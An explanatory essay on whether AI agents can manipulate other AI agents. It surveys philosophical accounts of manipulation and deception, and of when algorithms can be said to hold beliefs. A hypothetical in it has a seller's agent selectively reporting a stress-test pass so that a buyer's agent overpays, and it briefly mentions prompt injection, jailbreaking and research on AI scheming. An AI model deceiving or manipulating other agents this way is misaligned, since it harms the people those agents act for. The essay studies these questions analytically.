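# Whether AI agents can manipulate other AI agents, and when an algorithm counts as the one manipulated

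## Manipulation, deception and artificial agents

An AI agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses what to do and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. People and firms use such agents to buy, sell, trade and negotiate, often with other agents. Manipulation, roughly, is influence that steers a target by exploiting or bypassing its way of forming judgements, typically without the target noticing. Philosophers developed the concept to describe how people manipulate each other, and AI researchers then borrowed it to describe what software might do to its users. It is less clear whether the concept applies when the target is also software. If one agent gives another misleading information about some goods and the second agent overpays, some observers may call that manipulation, while others may reply that nobody can manipulate a machine and that the seller merely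 took advantage of a badly built program.

### Agents and the people they act for

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that use tools and interact with their surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. This description covers both narrow agents and language-model agents, which are very different. A narrow agent, such as a program that reads prices and order volumes and places trades, does one kind of task, takes few inputs and has little knowledge beyond them. A language-model agent relies on a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text, to make its choices, and it can use tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

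*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) mostly discusses assistants based on language models. It defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. Earlier products such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa relied on narrow AI for tasks such as interpreting spoken requests. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguished "language agents", which could only produce text, from "delegate agents", which took actions for a person, though it acknowledged that anyone could blur the distinction by connecting the text output to a machine. An agent that writes messages to a seller and then pays combines the two roles.

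An agent's owner is the person or firm it acts for, and who gains or loses by its transactions. Lawyers usually call the owner the "principal". An owner need not have built the agent and may not know how it reaches its decisions.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

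A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might mention its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% fatality rate. The two figures carry the same information, yet some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the first. Those who define manipulation as bypassing reason would point out that the wording influences the patient without entering into her deliberation. But it is unclear how literally to take "bypass". On a strict reading, hardly anything qualifies except hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and those would qualify only if they were as effective as films portray them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum use a looser definition, hidden influence, which covers the surgeon but not nagging or guilt trips, since the targets of those usually know what is going on. A still looser definition, any influence that is not rational, would include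 dressing up for a job interview.

Massimo Renzo's account avoids some of the problems with the view that manipulation literally bypasses reasoning. On his view, the manipulator works through the target's reasoning, exploiting her capacity to act on reasons so that she responds to them badly. This idea is more useful for artificial agents. A program that calculates correctly from doctored inputs has skipped none of its usual steps, so anyone who wants to call it a victim of manipulation needs an account on which manipulation can operate through working faculties.

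The trickery account of manipulation extends the idea of deception from false beliefs to other faulty mental states. For example, someone makes a friend feel far too guilty about a missed dinner, and the friend then agrees to a large favour. The friend may have no false belief about the dinner, but the guilt is out of proportion. Robert Noggle, who defended an early form of this account, held that beliefs, desires and emotions each have their own standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Defenders of the account disagree over whether the induced state must actually be faulty or the manipulator must regard it as faulty. The two tests usually give the same answer between people, but they can give different answers when the manipulator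 is a program, because it may have no opinion about which beliefs are faulty and may simply produce whatever output led to sales in the past.

On the pressure account, a teenager who nags for a new phone until her parent gives in is manipulating the parent. She hides nothing and tells no lies, but she makes refusing unpleasant, and the parent gives in to end the nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that the target can hardly resist. Most writers who defend this account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so the account competes with the others less than it first appears to.

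Several philosophers have tried to cover the different forms of manipulation in a single account. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as working either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In 2025 Noggle argued that both trickery and pressure work by inducing a mistake, and that under pressure the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. According to the encyclopedia, this last claim has yet to prove convincing. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on a strict definition and treated manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, held together by the metaphor of operating a person as if she were a mechanism. The metaphor fits artificial agents awkwardly, because a program already is a mechanism and everyone who uses it operates it.

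### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, while coercion changes her options. A mugger who demands a wallet relies on the victim's judgement, because handing over the wallet is the sensible choice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes coercion, which leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact, from manipulation, which compromises it. A seller's agent that says "pay by noon or the offer lapses" changes the terms of the deal if the deadline is real. If the agent invented the deadline to hurry the buyer, it has tampered with how the buyer decides.

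Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, which seems right for present purposes, since the guilt trip and the nagging teenager are examples of manipulation without false beliefs. Manipulation doesn't require false statements either. A man who doesn't want his friend to board a plane can tell her about real recent crashes and let her overestimate the risk.

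On its usual definition deception requires a deceiver who intends the false belief, and that is hard to establish for software. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by borrowing a definition from the study of animal signals. In their adaptation, a signal is deceptive under three conditions:

- the receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller (and the absence of a signal can count);
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant that X was the case;
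- X is not the case.

These conditions do not require an intention to deceive. They distinguish deception from error by whether the system benefits, so a false output that gains it nothing counts as a mistake. Researchers can often check whether an AI system benefits by looking at the objective its developers trained it on. The definition is broad enough that a white lie told for the listener's good still counts as deception if the teller benefits too. Kenton and colleagues accept this because, they argue, people would rather know when an AI system is telling them something untrue.

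### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identified four dimensions along which existing definitions of manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They did not propose a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. The researchers define this precisely with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the system's decisions, features of its environment and the quantity that training optimises, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the system's action through some feature X to that quantity, the system has an incentive to control X. For instance, a recommender system that earns reward from clicks has an incentive to change what its users like, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to please later. A system may never learn to act on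 such an incentive, and manipulation can also arise without one. A language model, for example, can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

Intent is meant to separate a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that produces the behaviour by accident. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective, and they take no position on whether it has a mind. One test they discuss, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system performed the action, that it had an alternative, and that, given its own model of the world and its own goals, no alternative was expected to achieve more. This test is hard to apply to a language model because an outsider can't read its goals directly and has to infer them.

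Some writers drop intent from the definition of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues drop it from their definition of deception too. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces it with indifference. On his account, a manipulator aims at an effect and chooses its means for some purpose other than showing the target what reasons she has. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which has the function of keeping people watching and selects videos regardless of whether they offer the viewer any reason to watch. This definition readily covers software as the manipulator, but it may cover too much. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

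For Carroll and colleagues, an AI system's influence is more covert the less a person knows about the way it is trying to affect what she does, believes or wants. They think manipulation probably requires covertness. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. This view conflicts with the pressure account, under which the nagging teenager manipulates openly. It also leaves open what the target must be unaware of, since most people who use a recommender system know that it exists but not how it works.

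The researchers use a counterfactual test for harm: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. It is hard to describe the world without the action. People's tastes and opinions change anyway, so comparing someone with how she was at the start would count every change as harm, including what she learned from the news. A purchase is easier to assess because it has a price and it is easy to imagine not buying. On most views, manipulation also doesn't have to be harmful, because people sometimes manipulate someone for that person's own good.

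Incentive and intent describe the party doing the influencing, and researchers have put considerable effort into applying them to software. Covertness and harm describe the target, and their definitions assume that the target is a person.

### Definitions written for human targets

Nearly all recent work on AI assumes that the target of manipulation is a human. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing "someone's beliefs or behaviour" to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and their chapter on it deals with chatbots, scams and propaganda aimed at people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, refers to shaping "another person's beliefs, emotions, or decisions". In Kenton and colleagues' definition, "the human" registers something and responds, although they adapted it from a definition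 of signalling that biologists had written for animals.

Some papers leave unclear whether the target of manipulation must be human. Carroll and colleagues first describe agents that alter the behaviour and mental states of "other intelligent systems (such as humans)", which allows for other targets, but then define covertness in terms of a human. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains manipulation as the covert undermining of a person's decision-making, but also lists third parties "manipulating AI agents" through prompt injection or jailbreaking among the field's problems. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, and jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model drops its safeguards. Neither is obviously the same as misleading an agent about the world. An attacker who overwrites an agent's instructions has carried out an exploit,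 which may not involve the agent's judgement about laptops or share prices at all.

Most of these researchers set out to protect people from software, so they defined their terms with only people in mind. Their human-centred wording is therefore poor evidence that nothing else could be a target of manipulation.

### Ana's laptop

In a hypothetical transaction, Ana sends an agent to buy a used laptop, and a seller's agent offers it one for $480. A sound laptop is worth $600 to Ana and a faulty one $200. Her agent cannot inspect the laptop and initially estimates a 50% chance that it is sound.

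Suppose that the agent buys whenever the expected value to Ana exceeds the price. If *p* is the chance that the laptop is sound, the expected value in dollars is

600*p* + 200(1 − *p*) = 200 + 400*p*.

At 50% the expected value is $400, which is less than the $480 price, so Ana's agent declines. It would buy only if the chance were above 70%. The seller's agent now arranges misleading evidence about the laptop's condition, and Ana's agent raises its estimate to 90%. The expected value becomes $560, so Ana's agent pays the $480. The calculation is the same whether the evidence contains a falsehood or only a slanted selection of true facts.

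Trickery is the natural description of what the seller's agent did. Coercion does not fit, since Ana's agent could have walked away at any point, and neither does pressure. The seller's agent did not literally bypass anything either, because Ana's agent took in evidence, revised its estimate and compared two numbers, as its designers intended. But trickery requires a target that can hold a faulty belief, and the example includes only a number that moved from 0.5 to 0.9. Did Ana's agent believe anything about the laptop? If it did, did the seller's agent manipulate it, or can only a person be manipulated? And who was harmed, the agent that made the bad purchase or Ana, who never saw the evidence and whose $480 it was?

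## When an algorithm can be said to have beliefs

Ana's agent raised its estimate that the laptop was sound from 50% to 90%, and then bought the laptop, which it had been declining to buy. We would naturally say that the agent came to believe the laptop was sound. In the 1970s, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended describing machines this way, starting with a machine much simpler than a shopping agent.

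### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heating is running, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes.

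McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly being provocative. But he thought the description was modestly useful, because the same few beliefs describe all thermostats even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house overheated, McCarthy considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

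The case for attributing beliefs is stronger for complicated programs. Even an engineer with a program's full code usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may take too long. If a shared computer won't run someone's job, the quickest way to find the fault may be to ask whether the system believes the user's quota has run out. An owner whose agent has overpaid for a laptop would probably also start by asking what the agent believed.

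McCarthy judged whole sets of beliefs instead of single ones. A good set should include the obvious consequences of its beliefs, change sensibly as information comes in, and be fairly consistent. Together with the machine's goals, it should also explain what the machine does. If two sets meet these criteria equally well, the smaller one is better, so a stone has no beliefs by this standard.

### The intentional stance

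In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. He called this strategy the intentional stance. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett also described two other ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as its designers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it up.

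Dennett himself raised an obvious difficulty for the intentional stance: someone could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This would correctly predict, every time, that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replied that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and had chosen the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and computers, however, the intentional stance often gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by any other method.

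On Dennett's view, an observer is free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it then works is an objective fact, so belief doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. He imagined Martian physicists who could compute the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but if they never took the intentional stance, they would fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

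An attributable belief is one that observers are justified in ascribing to a system because it explains and predicts what the system does. Ascribing such a belief doesn't settle whether the system is conscious. Attributable beliefs can be false. Dennett's working rule was to treat a system as believing the relevant truths it has had the chance to learn. A false belief therefore needs a special explanation, and Dennett listed deliberate fraud as one.

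### A definition that refers only to behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition of belief in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), a paper on deception by AI systems. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in two parts. An agent believes a proposition φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true; and
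2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

The belief is false if the agent meets both conditions and φ is false.

The definition uses a framework called structural causal games. Each game is a graph of causes and effects, like a causal influence diagram but with more than one agent. Chance variables, *X*, stand for facts that no agent controls. Decision variables, *D*, stand for choices, and utility variables, *U*, for what each agent is trying to maximise. A superscript shows which agent a decision or utility belongs to. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent observes something before choosing. Each agent has a policy, a rule that gives its choice (or the probabilities of its choices) for everything it might observe. Once the values of the *X* variables and the policies are fixed, every variable has a definite value, so a researcher can change what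 an agent observes and compute what it would have done. A proposition φ is any statement about the values of variables, such as "*X* is sound and *Y* is not 3".

In Ana's transaction, *X* is the laptop's condition, sound or faulty. The seller's agent S chooses the evidence, *D*^S. Ana's agent T observes the evidence but not *X*, and chooses *D*^T, buy or decline. Its utility *U*^T is 600 − 480 = 120 if it buys a sound laptop, 200 − 480 = −280 if it buys a faulty one, and 0 if it declines. Let φ be "*X* = sound". Ana's agent bought the laptop, as it would have if it had observed that the laptop was sound. If it had observed a fault, it would have declined, because buying would have lost $280. It therefore believed that the laptop was sound, and if the laptop was faulty, that belief was false.

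Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a small war game between two artificial agents. The first is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it chooses whether to defend or retreat. The second sees that choice but not the first agent's strength, and wants to attack only if the first is weak. In equilibrium, the first agent always defends, even when it is weak, and the second attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the first agent is weak and defends, the second does not attack. It would have acted the same way if it had observed that the first was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the first was weak. Under the definition, the second agent therefore falsely believes that the first is strong.

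The definition is awkward to apply to purchases because the belief it attributes to an agent can change with the price alone. Before the misleading evidence arrived, Ana's agent put the chance of a sound laptop at 50%, so the laptop's expected value was $400. The agent declined to pay $480, just as it would have if it had observed a fault, so by the two conditions it believed the laptop was faulty. With the same 50% estimate, it would have bought the laptop at $380, and by the same conditions it would have believed the laptop was sound. An all-or-nothing definition infers a belief from one choice, but a choice about money depends on the price as well as the evidence. It is better to ask how strongly the agent believes something.

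### What a purchase reveals

At $480, Ana's agent buys only if *p*, its estimate of the chance that the laptop is sound, is at least 0.7. A purchase therefore shows that its belief is at least that strong, even to an observer who can't see *p*. At any price *c* between $200 and $600, the threshold is (*c* − 200)/400, so offering several prices narrows the range of possible beliefs. An agent that would buy at $540 but not at $580 has a belief between 0.85 and 0.95.

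The inference assumes that the agent shares Ana's valuations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often makes it possible to predict the third. An observer who sees only the action does not know the other two. If the agent valued a faulty laptop at $400 instead of $200, it would buy at $480 with a belief of only 0.4.

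A single purchase also fits a program that buys everything without estimating anything. That program fails Ward and colleagues' second condition because it would still buy if it observed a fault. An observer can test this directly by showing the agent a cracked motherboard. Another test is to raise the price to $620, since no belief about the laptop could justify buying at that price.

Better tests give the agent a different kind of choice. Suppose someone offers the agent a warranty that pays Ana $400 if the laptop proves faulty. The warranty is worth 400(1 − *p*), which is at most $120 if *p* is at least 0.7. An agent that bought at $480 because of its belief should therefore refuse a warranty costing $150. "Always buy" gives the wrong prediction here, and so does a rule such as "buy if the listing contains the word *refurbished*". An observer can also eliminate the second rule by presenting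 the same information in other words or in a photograph. No finite number of tests eliminates every possible rule, but the remaining rules keep getting longer, while the description in terms of a belief and a set of valuations stays the same length.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

Many people think this makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. A thermostat heats the room as though it had observed that the room was cold, and it would not have done so if its sensor had registered warmth, so it seems to satisfy the behavioural definition. The philosopher John Searle found the idea that a thermostat has beliefs comic. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he professed to admire McCarthy's courage and recounted asking him what his thermostat believed. A lookup table, which stores a ready-made response to every possible input, raises the same worry because it could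 pass all the tests in the laptop example without estimating anything.

One view is that an algorithm has beliefs only if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior more compactly than a plain description does. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this kind of compactness with black-and-white images of 900 dots. Listing every dot in such an image takes 900 bits. If the image shows five black bars with some stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He thought that beliefs are real in this way.

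Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compared two explanations of a system's behaviour. As a "device", the system follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. As an "agent", it pursues some goal more or less rationally. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

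where *M*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals, and *M*_d its probability averaged over possible device rules. In their test, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device rule had to give a move for each of 24 situations, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, whereas there were only four goals to consider. They found that some paths fitted a goal better and others a device.

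On this approach, Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much simpler to describe by its goal, even when it runs without search and only reacts to the position. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

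The AlphaGo example also shows a limit of the compactness reply. A huge lookup table that always bought laptops sensibly would be very long to write down but very easy to describe in terms of beliefs, so by the compactness test it would have beliefs. This matters less in practice, because a table covering 300 yes-or-no features of a listing would need about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a table small enough to build would usually have a short mechanical description. Still, anyone who thinks that even the impossibly large table would lack beliefs needs some other requirement.

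*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a condition for attributing beliefs, which it calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. The paper argues that "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does cover them, and so adds something that a description of the mechanism leaves out. A simple thermostat would fail this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does.

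Some researchers doubt that any such test finds a real boundary. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats the stance as a perspective that an observer may or may not take, not a property of the system. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle by their behaviour. Even if there is no sharp line between believers and everything else, a purchase at $480 still supports predictions about warranties and other prices.

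### Requiring something inside the system

The other main reply is that a belief requires the right kind of internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many accounts of belief need no such state, but think that behaviour is poor evidence of what a language model believes. The standard way to find out what a person believes is to offer them a bet, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read all of the model's internal numbers. They can train a probe, a small separate program that uses some of those numbers to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true.

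Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey logic and probability, and shouldn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
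- Use: the model should actually rely on it in deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single requirement is enough to show that an algorithm has beliefs. An earlier research team had trained probes that seemed accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up something correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

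A lookup table would fail the use requirement because nothing in it marks a sentence as true and then guides the output. Ana's agent does better. It stores an explicit estimate of the chance that the laptop has no fault, treats the chance of a fault as one minus that estimate, and multiplies both by dollar values to decide whether to buy. Whether it meets the accuracy requirement would depend on its record with other laptops. That requirement concerns how the representation performs in general, so the agent could meet it and still have a false belief about one laptop. The uniformity requirement hardly applies to a program with a single subject. Some trading programs also store explicit beliefs about the market.

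### The debate over language models

Language models are harder to assess, because their designers did not give them a variable labelled "probability that the laptop is sound". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether researchers can predict a model's choices by treating it as if it had such a variable. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which direction a social science experiment's result will go. For each case they asked the model 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen that called for a decision.

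They then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers. For a decision, their model is

log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*, with *b* > 0,

where the log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of that probability divided by one minus it. A higher *z* must always make the action more likely, which stops the hidden number from encoding just any pattern of behaviour. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

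This worked well for highly capable models. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for weaker models were much worse. Smolin and Wilder also posed the same decision in three forms: as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. A bet that gains *r* if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). Ana's purchase is such a bet. It gains $120 or loses $280, so *r* is 3/7 and the threshold is 0.7. Weaker models changed their thresholds depending on the form of the question, but the strongest models mostly did not.

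This is good evidence that capable language models have attributable beliefs, at least in one-off decisions with two possible states of the world. It is less clear what exactly has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then report a probability. About half the variation in the reports for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to produce. Two copies of the same shopping agent could therefore read the same listing and form different beliefs. Other researchers attribute beliefs to the persona, or character, that a model adopts. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which later training selects an "Assistant" persona with its own goals, beliefs and values.

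Asking a model what it believes is a fairly good shortcut. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. But a stated probability need not be the one behind the model's choices, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a way to test whether it is. Suppose an agent reports an 80% chance for each of a hundred laptops and buys only some of them. If the ones it buys turn out sound more often than the ones it declines, it was acting on information that its reports left out. Inferring a belief from a choice also requires knowing the agent's valuations, and *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that language models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. If Ana's agent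 were a language model, she would have to check that it was using her figures before she could safely infer a belief of 0.7 from a purchase.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) are more doubtful. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, they tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five very secure claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Moon landings happened. They challenged the claims with social pressure and general scepticism rather than evidence, for example by getting a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends should trust each other. Some of the earlier models then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found conversations that led models to reverse or suspend these commitments. They conclude that the claims did not work as core beliefs, which people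 protect even when they can't answer a challenge. Models could still have ordinary beliefs, such as beliefs about a laptop, and an agent should be ready to change those, though not for the sake of a friendship.

Smith and colleagues add that when a prompt changes what a model says, it can be hard to tell whether the model has changed its belief, started playing a role, or begun to mislead. A purely conversational model provides little other evidence, because all its actions are utterances. They suggest that models that can do more than talk may be easier to interpret. An agent that spends money seems a good example.

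Other sceptics reject the whole approach. *AI and World Models* (2026) regards the intentional stance towards language models as a misconception arising from a human instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because training teaches these models to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein had already answered an earlier argument of this sort by pointing out that the aim of a training process does not settle how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans keep track of the truth about many things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) goes further, arguing that language models meet key conditions from several leading philosophical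 theories of representation.

The behavioural results can't settle this dispute, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models believe anything. But the sceptic would still need a way to predict which laptops the agent will buy, and saying that it has beliefs about tokens doesn't help much.

### From the thermostat to the language-model agent

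Dennett's thermostat example suggests a way to order these systems. He conceded that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it "believes" that some quantity is too high or too low, and an engineer could use the same mechanism to regulate a water tank or a train. Dennett then imagined adding an eye that can spot shivering occupants, then an ear, then enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and finally the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more reasonable to take its states to be about the temperature of its particular room.

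A program that always buys isn't on this scale, since nothing it could observe would change what it does. One that buys whenever the seller's rating is above four stars is close to the thermostat. Ana's agent is higher up, because it combines different kinds of evidence into a single estimate and uses that estimate to respond to any price. But the estimate is about the laptop mainly because of what the agent is connected to, and with other inputs the same code might price used bicycles. A language-model agent can connect the laptop's condition with the seller's wording, the age of the laptop model and the cost of a new battery, and can act on the result in ways nobody listed in advance.

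The narrow agent's belief is also easier to determine, because it is an exact number that anyone with access to the program can look up. A language-model agent's belief has to be inferred from noisy answers and may shift with the wording of a conversation. McCarthy expected something like this in 1979, when he wrote that ascribing beliefs to machines is most straightforward when their structure is known and most useful when it is not.

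## The argument that an algorithm can be manipulated

Ana's agent came to believe, falsely, that the laptop was sound, because the seller's agent arranged the evidence. The case for calling this manipulation rests on three premises:

1. A party manipulates a target if, covertly and for its own advantage, it steers the target's choices by exploiting the way the target forms the states that guide them.
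2. Some autonomous algorithms have states that guide their choices and that observers can justifiably describe as beliefs.
3. Another party can, covertly and for its own advantage, steer such an algorithm's choices by exploiting the way it forms those beliefs.
4. Therefore, another party can manipulate some autonomous algorithms.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Hal Ashton, a Cambridge researcher, has worked on several of its parts, though usually with people as the targets. For example, *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses mechanisms that manipulate human preferences and behaviour. The first premise leaves out the manipulator's intent. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* suggests doing this for algorithms, which seem to have no intentions.

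The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The tests for belief support the second premise. The laptop example shows how the third could be true. Suppose a sound laptop passes a stress test 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. Ana's agent knows this and initially estimates a 50% chance that the laptop is sound. The seller's agent runs the test ten times on a faulty laptop, gets nine failures and one pass, and sends only the pass. Ana's agent treats it as the result of a single test. Because a pass is nine times as likely from a sound laptop as from a faulty one, the agent's estimate rises to 90%.

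However, a seller can run ten tests and send only a pass. The chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for a faulty laptop and nearly 100% for a sound one. A buyer's agent that allowed for this would have raised its estimate that the laptop was sound only to 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 61%. The laptop's expected value would then have been about $442, so the agent would have declined to pay $480. The seller's agent said nothing false, but it profited from the buyer's assumption that sellers report every test they run.

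That leaves the first premise, which allows a target that is not a person. Most of the objections are aimed at it.

### "A human (or other agent)"

So broad a definition has some precedent. Under the definition in the first version of Carroll and colleagues' paper, which Ashton co-wrote, an AI system manipulates if it behaves as though it is deliberately and secretly acting on an incentive to change "a human (or other agent)". On that wording, one shopping agent could manipulate another. The published version dropped the definition and kept only the discussion of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, still quotes the earlier wording.

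Carroll and colleagues removed the whole definition, including the words in brackets, so the change isn't evidence that they had decided against non-human targets. The published version still describes its subject as the ways AI systems might influence "humans (or other systems)". But the bracketed words gave little support to the claim that an algorithm can be manipulated. The first version explained covertness as a human's lack of awareness, which leaves open what covertness would mean for a shopping agent. The definition was also too broad, since it would have covered a maintenance program that silently updated another agent's software to meet the program's own goals, which few people would call manipulation. Requiring the manipulator to exploit how the target forms its beliefs excludes such cases.

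### No mind to deceive

Many people will object that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind. On this view, changing a stored number from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't deceive the machine, just as breathing on a thermostat doesn't deceive the thermostat.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with earlier research on ape language, gives some support to this caution. It advises researchers to be careful with words that imply mental states. To count as deceiving, it says, an agent must mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. But this condition concerns what the deceiver represents, and researchers can try to establish that by experiment. If representations are enough for the deceiver, it is hard to see why the target should need more. Ana's agent stores an inaccurate representation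 of the laptop and acts on it. (By the same strict wording, the seller's agent did not deceive anyone, because the test result was genuine. That is a reason not to reduce manipulation to deception.)

The objection is therefore about whether algorithms have beliefs. Smith and colleagues note that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead, and presumably it can't be misled either. Anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject the second premise and, with it, the argument. But if beliefs can be attributed to algorithms, those beliefs can be false, and other parties can cause them to be false.

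Language models complicate the argument, because a model that agrees with a seller's story may only be playing a role. If it then spends Ana's money, she has lost the money whether or not the model believed the story, but a false belief about the laptop may not be why the model spent it.

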